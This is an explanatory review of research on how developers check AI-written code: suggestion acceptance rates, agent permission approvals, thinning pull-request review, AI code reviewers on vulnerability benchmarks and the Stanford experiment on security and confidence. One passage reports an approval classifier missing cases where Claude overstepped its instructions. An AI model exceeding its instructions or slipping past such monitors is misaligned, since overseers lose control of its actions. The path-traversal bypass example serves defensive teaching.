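| Sahoo and colleagues, 2023–24 data | Returning users, strong acceptance | 49.1% |
| Bakal and colleagues, 2024 data | Partial acceptance counts in full | 33% |
| Al Awad and colleagues, 2025 | Refused if the developer asks for another suggestion or is inactive for 30 seconds | 18.4%, then 34.2% with the filter |
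| de Moor and colleagues, 2026 | Accepted with the Tab key, divided by all those shown | 31% |

### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

An acceptance rate of 30% may not indicate careful review, even though it means developers turn down 70% of the suggestions they see. A small invented example shows why.

Ana and Ben each see 100 suggestions, of which 10 are insecure. Ana reads every line before deciding. She accepts 30 suggestions and recognizes nine of the insecure ones. Ben also accepts 30, but he accepts any suggestion that is short and looks like the code around it. The insecure suggestions look no different from the others, so he accepts three of them, the same rate as for the rest.

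| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| Suggestions read line by line | 100 | 0 |
| Insecure suggestions accepted | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A usage log contains only the first three rows, which are the same for Ana and Ben. It doesn't include the review rate (the share of suggestions a developer reviews), which is 100% for Ana and zero for Ben, or the factor a, which is 10% for Ana and 30% for Ben.

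Ana's result also depends on what she knows. If she read every line but had never heard of SQL injection, she might accept three insecure suggestions as well, so even a log that somehow recorded reading would not be enough to estimate a. (Ben's rule is only an illustration. Jiang and colleagues' finding about length suggests that developers at that company did not simply choose the shorter suggestions.)

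The same problem arises with other definitions of acceptance. Perry and colleagues, for example, counted code as accepted when participants copied it from a chat window.

### Programmers who labeled their own sessions

Researchers have to ask people or watch them to learn whether they check suggestions. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) did both and comes closest to measuring review of inline completions. Its 21 participants, recruited through developer mailing lists at a large organization, included software engineers, researchers and graduate interns. Eleven had never used Copilot, and 19 worked in Python during the study.

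Each participant spent up to 20 minutes on one of eight programming tasks, such as analyzing a data set or adding a feature to existing code. The software recorded the screen and logged when Copilot showed a suggestion and when the participant accepted or rejected it. Immediately afterwards, the participant watched the recording, which was split into short segments at these events, and labeled what they had been doing in each one.

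There were 12 labels. Five described work that the assistant creates:

- thinking about or verifying a suggestion
- deferring thought, which means accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to do so later
- waiting for a suggestion
- writing a prompt
- editing the last accepted suggestion

The other seven were writing new code, thinking about what to write, editing their own code, testing or debugging, looking up documentation, writing documentation, and not thinking about the code. Participants applied 3,137 labels in total.

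Participants spent an average of 22.4% of the session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. The five assistant-related activities together took just over half of the session. Time spent verifying varied widely among participants, but all except one spent at least a tenth of their time on it.

Participants accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions they saw, a rate close to those in the commercial logs. Individual rates ranged from 14% to 61%. Averaging the individual rates, as ZoomInfo did, gives a slightly higher figure of 36.5%.

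The labels also help explain refusals. Participants accepted only 7% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing new code, and they often kept typing without stopping to verify them. Many refusals in a log may therefore come from people who were busy with something else and didn't judge the code.

Participants labeled 61 segments as deferred thought and accepted 98% of the suggestions shown in those segments. If each segment corresponds to one suggestion, that is about one in six of the suggestions they accepted. Some accepted suggestions to see the code with normal coloring instead of gray text. Others wanted to see where a series of suggestions was leading, because Copilot sometimes offered a function one line at a time and the first lines made little sense without the rest. Deferred suggestions were about as long as those that participants verified first, so length does not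 seem to have been the reason.

When participants accepted a suggestion and deferred verifying it, they verified the code immediately afterward in 53.2% of cases. In the rest, they did something else first, so any check came later. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had deferred, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting. Participants who deferred review often still did it, but until then the file contained code they had not fully checked and would often want to change.

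Deferred checking also makes logs misleading about time. For deferred suggestions, the average time between display and acceptance was about 3 seconds. Including the checking that came afterwards raised the average verification time to about 15 seconds. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferral inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend measuring how many suggestions survive for a period such as ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues had already collected this measure, but it has the problem described above, since a flaw that nobody notices also survives.

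These results probably overstate how much checking happens in ordinary work. The participants knew that researchers would study their sessions, and half of them were trying an unfamiliar tool. They also worked on short tasks with a version of Copilot from August 2022, and someone who has used an assistant every day for a year may well check less. "Verifying" was the participants' own label and could mean anything from a glance to a careful reading. Mozannar and colleagues state that they did not study security vulnerabilities, and a participant could have spent a fifth of the session verifying code without considering how an attacker might use it.

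### When acceptance becomes the goal

Companies started using acceptance rates to find out whether their assistants were useful. Ziegler and colleagues compared Copilot's logs with survey answers about productivity, including whether developers felt they finished tasks faster and found their work less frustrating. Acceptance rate correlated with these answers better than any other measure they tried, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between developers. The share of accepted completions still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with felt productivity. The researchers think this is because a rough suggestion can be a useful template even if the developer rewrites it.

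Acceptance then became a common measure of success. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic analysis of Copilot, uses it "as an indicator of impact and productivity". GitHub's *Research* (2024), on Copilot at the consulting firm Accenture, defined success in its company-wide analysis of adoption as whether developers accepted a suggestion. ZoomInfo adopted the measure because GitHub recommended it. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) still discusses acceptance rates in its review of research on productivity gains.

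Developers can also misjudge how AI affects their productivity. De Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current tools.

Ziegler and colleagues warn against optimizing for acceptance. A company could split each suggestion in half and offer the parts one after the other, turning one acceptance into two without helping anyone. They also note that a developer with a faulty Tab key might accept 80% of suggestions by accident but probably wouldn't be more productive.

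The same incentive could work against security. A warning that made developers stop and read a risky suggestion would probably lower the acceptance rate, even if it kept flaws out of the program. A company that judged its assistant by acceptance would have a reason to remove the warning. Acceptance can also affect the suggestions themselves. De Moor and colleagues describe a system from the coding tool Cursor that learns from developers' live decisions to accept or reject suggestions. If developers accept insecure code as readily as secure code, such training would not teach the model to avoid insecure code.

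None of these log studies checked whether the accepted code was secure. Privacy is one obstacle. Al Awad and colleagues kept no code, and JetBrains collected the code surrounding its completions only from internal users. But the log Jiang and colleagues used includes the suggested code, the developer's decision and any later changes. A company with such a log could scan the accepted and refused suggestions separately to see whether developers accept insecure suggestions less often than suggestions overall.

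## How review changes when agents write whole changes

Developers using inline completions decide on each suggestion separately, usually a few lines at a time, whereas a coding agent can edit many files between one human decision and the next. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so a growing amount of code is written this way.

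Suppose a developer asks an agent to build the order-history page from the earlier example. The agent edits six files, runs the tests, corrects two errors and finishes with 400 changed lines. One of them joins the customer's text into a database query. If the agent asks before every action, that line appears in one of perhaps a dozen prompts, among requests to run tests. If it edits freely, the developer sees all 400 lines at the end and can keep them with one click. If it works in the cloud, nobody may see the code until the pull request, and the person who merges it may not be the person who asked for it. Acceptance can therefore mean approving an action, keeping a batch of edits or merging a pull request, and a record of one is weak evidence about the others.

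### Vibe coding

In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a way of working he called "vibe coding" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He accepted every change the agent made and wrote, "I don't read the diffs anymore" (a diff lists the lines a change adds and removes). He pasted error messages back without comment, and if a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he understood. He thought this approach was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

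Willison objected to calling all AI-assisted programming "vibe coding". He considers it ordinary software development if the developer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, even if a model wrote all of it. By this definition, a vibe coder does not read the code and so accepts every insecure suggestion, which makes *a* equal to 1 in the earlier formula. Vibe coders find flaws mainly by using the program, and the order-history page would seem to work perfectly when they used it.

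The boundary is less clear in practice. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that the two had started to converge in his own work, which he found disturbing.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The prompts cover commands as well as edits, so neither figure is an acceptance rate for code.

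The figures also exclude actions taken without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts. Since August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where a second model makes most of the approval decisions.

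Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be right, but the rate could also be high because most of the proposed actions were good. If 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions deserved refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. We can't judge users' attention from an approval rate without knowing how many actions they should have refused. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they are willing to say no. However, they may have rejected plans because they wanted a different feature, not because they spotted danger.

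Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to code in a test environment, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading the prompts. Every planted command deserved refusal, so good proposals can't explain the low refusal rate.

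The testers had no project of their own at stake, though, and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic used the result, along with the fact that its own classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, to justify a product decision. The testers were also reviewing commands to run rather than code to keep. An insecure database query that works is presumably harder to recognize as dangerous than a command chosen for being clearly dangerous.

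Auto mode would not catch the query either. As Anthropic describes it, edits inside the project folder go ahead without a classifier check because the developer can review them later through version control. The classifier looks for actions such as deleting shared data or sending secrets elsewhere. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action.

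Experienced users give the agent more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong.

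That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that gets stuck or misunderstands the task, but a vulnerability usually gives no sign that anything is wrong. Growing trust may not fully explain the trend. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study, cautions that some users may simply be adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who found the agent reliable.

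### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens to review inside a company. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

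| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but part of that increase happened across the whole company at once and may have had causes other than AI. The study's main estimate of the gain from each developer's own use of AI is a factor of about 1.5. The company also had more developers, so total output rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

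For every 100 pull requests before the change, about 39 received a written human comment and 61 did not. With 3.1 times the volume, about 65 received one and 245 did not. This calculation is rough because the two starting periods may not match exactly, but it suggests that people commented on more pull requests than before while the number without comments quadrupled. Reviewers may have read some of the pull requests carefully before approving them without comment, but the records can't show this.

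After adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change, He et al. also found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. They were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other work in the same month. Human review became less common for all pull requests at this company, but reviewers do not seem to have approved AI-written code with less scrutiny because of its label.

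Delays eventually eased, mainly because fewer changes went through a full review. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise in volume, at least 114 hours at the peak, and at least 73 hours in 2026.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Human reviewers left about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, on both AI-written and other pull requests. AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

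At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly despite the thinner review. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project during the two weeks after an AI-authored change. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures could miss defects and maintenance problems.

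The revert rate is an even weaker measure of security. A team usually reverts a change because somebody notices that it broke something. The joined query returns the right orders, so nobody has a reason to revert it. When someone does find the vulnerability, perhaps years later, the natural fix is to correct that one line and keep the rest of the page. Less review could even lower the revert rate, since fewer people would be looking for problems.

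Counting later corrections would capture some problems that counting reverts misses. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) uses this approach for agent-written pull requests, and cites a finding by Rahman and Shihab that developers modify agent code less often than human code. When they do modify agent code, they more often correct an error than adapt the code to a new need, while the opposite is true for human code. These counts still leave out errors that nobody notices.

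### Agent-written changes in open projects

Open-source projects publish their pull requests, so researchers can study them in large numbers. Most researchers use AIDev, a collection of more than 930,000 agent-written pull requests gathered from GitHub in 2025. A commonly used subset covers 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects that at least 100 users have starred. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that the data don't show whether an agent was working on its own or under a developer's direction.

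Maintainers turn down many of these changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests (61%) in projects with at least 500 stars. In the 256 projects covered by *Will It Survive?* (2026), maintainers merged 2,302 of 4,563 agent pull requests (50%) and 2,386 of 3,132 human ones (76%). These two rates are not directly comparable with the 61% because they include pull requests that were still open.

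A higher rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers read the code carefully. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes one study that found most rejections resulted from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicated work, or failing builds and tests. It also summarizes another that found maintainers closed most rejected agent pull requests without commenting on any line of code. An insecure change that passes its tests may not get the attention that a failing change gets.

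*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers merge agent-written changes several times faster than human ones and discuss them less. This doesn't necessarily contradict the delays at the company, because the comparisons differ. The company study, by He and colleagues, compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. In open projects, the person who started the agent is often the only person who looks at its work. This was the case for 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human ones.

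The most detailed breakdown of who reviews these changes comes from Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. They found that 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests had no review at all, from either a person or an AI tool. But many of those were in projects for which the researchers had no human pull requests to compare. The picture changes when both kinds come from the same projects:

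| Pull requests | No review | AI reviewers only | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, same projects | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, agent-written and human-written changes were about equally likely to have a human reviewer. The 61.4% therefore reflects the projects at least as much as how people treat agents. In those projects, AI tools were more likely to be the only reviewers of agent-written code.

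About a quarter of human comments on agent pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. The remaining comments include brief approvals such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), so a human reviewer did not necessarily read the pull request closely.

Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. AIDev dates from 2025, so Duma and colleagues may have captured the period when review was rarest. Agarwal and colleagues also used a different collection from Duma and colleagues and counted only merged changes.

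They found that independent review is more common for agent-written changes than for human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less common if that developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues, who found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. None of these studies measured how many vulnerabilities the reviewers let through.

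### Replacing human reading with automated review

Agarwal and colleagues analyzed a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review to understand the dispute over whether people still need to read AI-written code. Some developers argue that agents now write code faster than people can read it and that human review has become a delay. They want AI reviewers to take over, or agents to check their own work. Others point out that review also teaches a team how its software works. If developers stop reading code, they may lose the understanding they need to judge whether a change is safe, even when a tool prompts them to. The researchers conclude that the outcome depends on the team's expertise and how it organizes review, but their evidence is opinions, not measured effects.

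*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures what automated reviewers can find. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, is built from 265 past changes to nine large projects, including the Firefox browser. Nearly all of the changes introduced a real vulnerability, and a few were attempted repairs that left one in place. Each AI reviewer received the change, its description and the surrounding code, but no hint about the flaw. It got credit only if it correctly explained the cause. Another model judged the explanations, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

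The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Four, led by Grok 4.6, found about three in four. Newer models did much better. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. But 23 vulnerabilities were missed by all eight models. If each model had missed flaws independently of the others, the expected number would be close to zero, so running several AI reviewers does not provide several independent checks.

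In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. In one nine-line change to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, the program could use memory it had already released. All eight models commented on the right file, but four described a different memory problem and three others called the line a logic bug. A person reading such a report might find the real flaw in the code, but another agent acting on it may repair something else and leave the vulnerability in place.

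These results do not show that AI reviewers are better than people. SecPRBench includes only changes that projects had already accepted, so any human review had failed on all 265, much as in Asare and colleagues' comparison of Copilot with human developers. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Even the leading model put the correct finding first in only about half of the cases, so a developer who reads just the top item would miss many vulnerabilities that the tool had found.

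Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, come closer to a comparison with people, although they tested for bugs of every kind. ("Lights-off" refers to factories that run without workers.) Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half people discovered it only afterwards. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, could list several findings, and the researchers checked its top five:

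| Who reviews | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Bugs that people found later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| AI reviewer | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The figures for human reviewers, including the 50%, result from how the researchers chose the tasks and do not measure how often humans detect bugs. The AI reviewer's figures are more informative. It found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a good reason to use one. But it also missed a fifth of the bugs they had caught, which is a drawback of using it to replace them. That fraction may shrink, since the best score on this benchmark rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026.

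The same AI reviewers did worse on larger changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines, and both matter for agent-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-authored pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. CRBugBench also ran 800 further tasks from two private code collections at a large company. Performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the project.

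The 82.1% for people and AI together depends on neither affecting the other's work, but the CRBugBench paper cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews shifted expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

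## The Stanford experiment on security and confidence

Usage logs and pull requests show what developers did with an AI assistant, but not what they would have written without one. Perry and colleagues at Stanford University studied this in an experiment with 47 people. They posted the first version of their results in November 2022 and published the final version a year later. They concluded that people with an AI assistant "wrote significantly less secure code" than people without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Other researchers often cite both claims.

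### Participants and tasks

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people through mailing lists and word of mouth. After some failed a short code-reading test or quit, 47 remained. Undergraduates made up 66% of the group, graduate students 19%, and professional programmers 15%. Most had five years of programming experience or less. Each participant had up to two hours and received a $30 gift card.

The researchers assigned participants to the two groups at random. They gave each person a two-in-three chance of getting the assistant because they wanted more data on how people used it. In the end, 33 people had the assistant (the AI group) and 14 did not (the control group). Everyone could search the web and knew that the problems were related to security.

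Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, but groups this small can still differ by chance. About 30% of each group had taken a security class (10 of 33 and 4 of 14). Median programming experience was six years in the control group and four in the AI group.

The assistant used codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. Participants typed a prompt into a separate panel and could copy the answer into their editor. They could also adjust the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. At the default of zero, the model picks the most likely continuation at each step.

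The researchers analyzed five tasks:

- encrypt and decrypt a piece of text (Python)
- sign a message with a secret key, so that others can verify who sent it (Python)
- open a file, but only if it is inside a particular folder (Python)
- add a student's name and age to a database table (JavaScript)
- turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000" (C)

A sixth task asked participants to display a user's text in a browser window. Perry and colleagues dropped it because the wording was too vague. Many participants put the text in a pop-up message or printed it to the console, which avoided the security problem the task was supposed to create.

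Two of the researchers graded every answer for correctness and security, and a third helped them settle disagreements. They also watched the screen recordings to work out whether each mistake came from the assistant, the web or the participant.

### Results by task

| Task | What the row counts | AI group (33 people) | Control group (14 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Secure answers | 21% | 43% |
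| Message signing | Secure answers | 3% | 21% |
| Restricted folder | Secure answers | 12% | 29% |
| Database | Answers open to SQL injection | 36% | 7% |
| C | Secure answers | 21% | 21% |

The encryption and C figures come from lecture slides by Perry and colleagues, which use the counts from the first version of the paper. Some counts changed slightly before publication.

On the encryption task, the AI group gave insecure answers significantly more often. Some participants submitted trivial ciphers, which scramble text in a way that is easy to reverse. In one example from the slides, the prompt was the wording of the task, and the assistant returned code that combined each character with a character from the key, repeating the key when it ran out. The code encrypts and decrypts correctly, so it passes a functional test, but the repeated key makes the encryption easy to break.

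Others chose a good cipher but left out authentication, which lets the recipient detect whether somebody has altered the message. The assistant gave one participant code that used a modern cipher, which produces an authentication tag for this purpose. The code didn't return the tag, so the participant assumed it wasn't needed. This person had taken a security class and had been programming for 48 years, longer than anyone else in the study. The participant with the second-longest experience, 44 years, was the one mentioned earlier who submitted insecure message-signing code after it passed their tests. Two people are too few to generalize from, but long experience evidently didn't guarantee catching these flaws.

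In the signing task, 3% of the AI group's answers were secure, compared with 21% of the control group's, but this gap doesn't show that the assistant made the usual mistake more common. That mistake was to use a library with an unsafe source of random numbers, despite a security warning in its documentation. In the results table of the paper's first version, 64% of each group made it. The AI group had a smaller share of secure answers because the researchers couldn't rate about a third of its answers, compared with two of 14 in the control group. The unrated answers were blank, didn't run, or relied on a library the researchers couldn't identify. The assistant may have made the task harder to finish.

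On the database task, the assistant often built its query by joining strings, the same flaw as in the order-history example. Twelve people in the AI group submitted a query open to SQL injection, and the researchers traced the flaw to the assistant in ten of those cases. Without the assistant, some of those ten people might still have made the same mistake or copied it from a website.

The results in C were mixed. The assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. Some participants solved an easier version of the task, such as printing the number without returning it, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes. The groups had the same share of secure answers, but only the AI group made integer-overflow mistakes, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. The assistant's code turned negative numbers positive by multiplying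 them by −1. This fails for −2,147,483,648, the smallest number a standard C integer can hold, because its positive counterpart is too large to fit.

### A folder check that anyone could bypass

Only the restricted-folder task included a security requirement in its instructions. The function had to open files inside a folder called `/safedir` and reject all others. One member of the AI group was a graduate student with 12 years of programming experience who had never taken a security class.

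The student first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, and received one that worked. The student then added an instruction not to open files outside `/safedir`. The assistant returned a function that refused any path that didn't begin with that name, roughly like this:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
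```

The student accepted the suggested code and submitted it. The code opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and rejects `/private/grades.txt`, as it should. But in a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". The path `/safedir/../private/grades.txt` passes the check because it begins with `/safedir`, and the code then opens the private file.

A symbolic link, which is an entry in one folder that points to a file somewhere else, can also get around the check, because a link inside `/safedir` can lead out of it. A safe function works out where the path leads before comparing the result with the permitted folder. Most participants who wrote secure answers already knew this or found it while searching the web.

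The student thought about security because the task required it, and asked the assistant for the restriction, but did not know that a path can begin in one folder and end in another. Across the AI group, the researchers traced a failure to handle symbolic links to the assistant in 73% of answers.

According to the slides, the control group did better because its members looked things up in documentation, while the AI group relied on the assistant. The signing library's security warning, for example, was on a page that participants had little reason to open if the assistant had already given them an answer. This explanation seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, for example by giving a third group both the assistant and the relevant documentation.

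### How strong the security result is

The most striking difference is on the database task, where 36% of the AI group wrote a query open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group (one person out of 14).

Perry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.041 for this difference, which matches a standard chi-squared test on 12 of 33 people with the assistant and 1 of 14 without it. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If one more person in the control group had made the mistake, the p-value would be about 0.13. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.07 even with the original numbers. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 1 to 47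 percentage points.

The published paper also contradicts itself on this figure. The text gives 7% for the control group, but the results table gives 21%, which is three people. With three, the p-value would be about 0.3. The reported p-value fits the text, so the table may be wrong, but the database result deserves little weight until someone checks it against the researchers' released data.

The researchers also used regressions to estimate the assistant's effect while adjusting for participants' security coursework, student status, and years of programming experience. The effect had a p-value of 0.056 across all five tasks combined, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and 0.018 for encryption alone.

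The encryption result isn't significant after correction for testing five tasks separately. If the assistant had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 23%. The correction therefore requires a p-value below 0.01 (0.05 divided by five) for the strongest of the five results.

These regressions are compatible with significant results in the task-by-task tests because the two analyses measure different things. The task-by-task tests compare how often each group gave a particular kind of answer, such as "insecure". The regressions divide all the answers to a task into secure and insecure, and the dividing line varies by task. For example, a partially secure answer counted as secure for encryption but insecure for signing. The regressions also adjust for experience, which matters because the control group had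 somewhat more. Each adjustment makes it harder to detect an effect in a sample of 47.

A p-value of 0.056 hardly differs from 0.049, and it is not evidence that the assistant was harmless. But "significantly less secure" is too strong as a general description of the results. Perry and colleagues wrote only "less secure" in an abstract for a 2023 workshop. The experiment gives moderate evidence that this assistant made these participants' code less secure. That evidence is clearest for encryption, but the experiment gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

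### Confidence in insecure code

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The AI group's average rating was higher than the control group's on every task.

The false confidence is the more troubling finding because a developer who believes an unsafe query is safe will probably move on without looking it up or asking a colleague.

Perry and colleagues also compared only the participants whose answers were insecure. On the encryption task, those in the AI group rated the security of their answers at 3.5 on average, and those in the control group at 2.0. The control group's average comes from just two people, which weakens what seems to be a direct measure of false confidence.

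Comparing only the participants who wrote insecure code has another problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve. The researchers assigned access to the assistant at random, but not who wrote insecure code. The two people in the control group who wrote insecure code may have been struggling and known it. In the AI group, many more people wrote insecure encryption code, probably including some who would have done well by hand and had good reason to feel confident in general. Average confidence among those who wrote insecure code could then be higher in the AI group even if the assistant hadn't changed anyone's confidence. Comparing everyone in each group avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence that access to the assistant raised confidence.

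Even that comparison doesn't show that any particular person's confidence was misplaced. Confidence may have risen because participants finished with code that looked professional, or because they knew less about the languages and judged the result by whether it ran. One participant who was weak in JavaScript wrote, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did." Another trusted the assistant because its answer used library functions, although on the signing task the flaw often came from using a library.

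The AI group also rated how much they trusted the assistant to produce secure code. On the restricted-folder task, people with insecure answers averaged 4.0, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. The same pattern appeared on the other tasks, although only four people in the AI group gave a secure answer on the folder task, and only one did on the signing task.

Distrust may protect developers, since a skeptical person has more reason to check the code. Skill could also explain the link between distrust and safer code, because more skilled people may both write safer code and see more of the assistant's mistakes. The survey came after the task, so participants may also have reported low trust because they had already found and fixed flaws in the assistant's answers.

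### Copying, editing and prompting

Perry and colleagues logged how often participants copied the assistant's answers into the editor. They reported the rates separately for people who had taken a security class and people who had not:

| Task | Answers copied, no security class | Answers copied, security class |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Message signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Restricted folder | 5.0% | 4.7% |
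| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| C | 0% | 0% |

People without security training copied a much larger share of the answers on the encryption and database tasks, but training made little or no difference on the other three tasks. The trained group had only ten people, and they may have differed from the others in ways besides their training.

These percentages are shares of answers, not of people. Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task. Someone who sent four prompts and submitted the last answer unchanged would have a copying rate of 25%, so even people who relied completely on the assistant may have a low rate. The graduate student in the folder example asked twice and accepted the second answer.

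The researchers also found that 87% of secure answers involved significant edits to the assistant's output. They suggest that writing secure code with an assistant may require informed changes rather than blind trust. However, they measured editing by comparing each submitted answer with the most similar output the assistant had given that participant. Someone who ignored the assistant and wrote the function by hand would also submit an answer very different from any of its outputs, so the 87% may partly reflect people who solved the task themselves.

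Participants who put more work into their prompts also tended to do better. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed the temperature gave an insecure answer, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. More randomness could have led the model away from a common but insecure pattern. The researchers mention a simpler possibility, that people comfortable with programming tools explore the settings more and also write better code. About half the participants did not change the temperature on any task.

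Participants who repeatedly fed the assistant's output back to it were less likely to produce secure code. One participant kept building on a suggested signing library without questioning the choice. Only about 1% of prompts mentioned security or safety, although all participants knew the problems were about security.

All of these are correlations within the AI group. The experiment randomized only access to the assistant, so it doesn't show whether asking developers to trust less, edit more or change the temperature would make their code safer. Researchers would have to randomize those behaviors too, for instance by showing some participants a warning before they copy code.

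### Whether the result holds for newer assistants

The experiment used codex-davinci-002, a model that is long out of date. It often returned code in the wrong language, and participants had to copy its answers by hand. Current models are much better at avoiding some of the weaknesses tested here, and they usually avoided SQL injection in Veracode's 2026 tests. The experiment's 36% figure is therefore not a usable estimate for developers today.

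Users' confidence could have changed in either direction since 2022. With a better assistant, high confidence would be justified more often. But a better assistant also makes fewer of the obvious mistakes that gave the experiment's participants a reason to be careful. A user who asks for C and gets JavaScript, for example, can see that the answer needs checking.

Perry and colleagues also cautioned that most participants were students, who had less at stake than developers at work and may have had weaker security backgrounds. They added that a company may test its code more thoroughly and have tools suited to its own projects. The researchers released their interface and data so that others could repeat the experiment, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the same five tasks with a current assistant.

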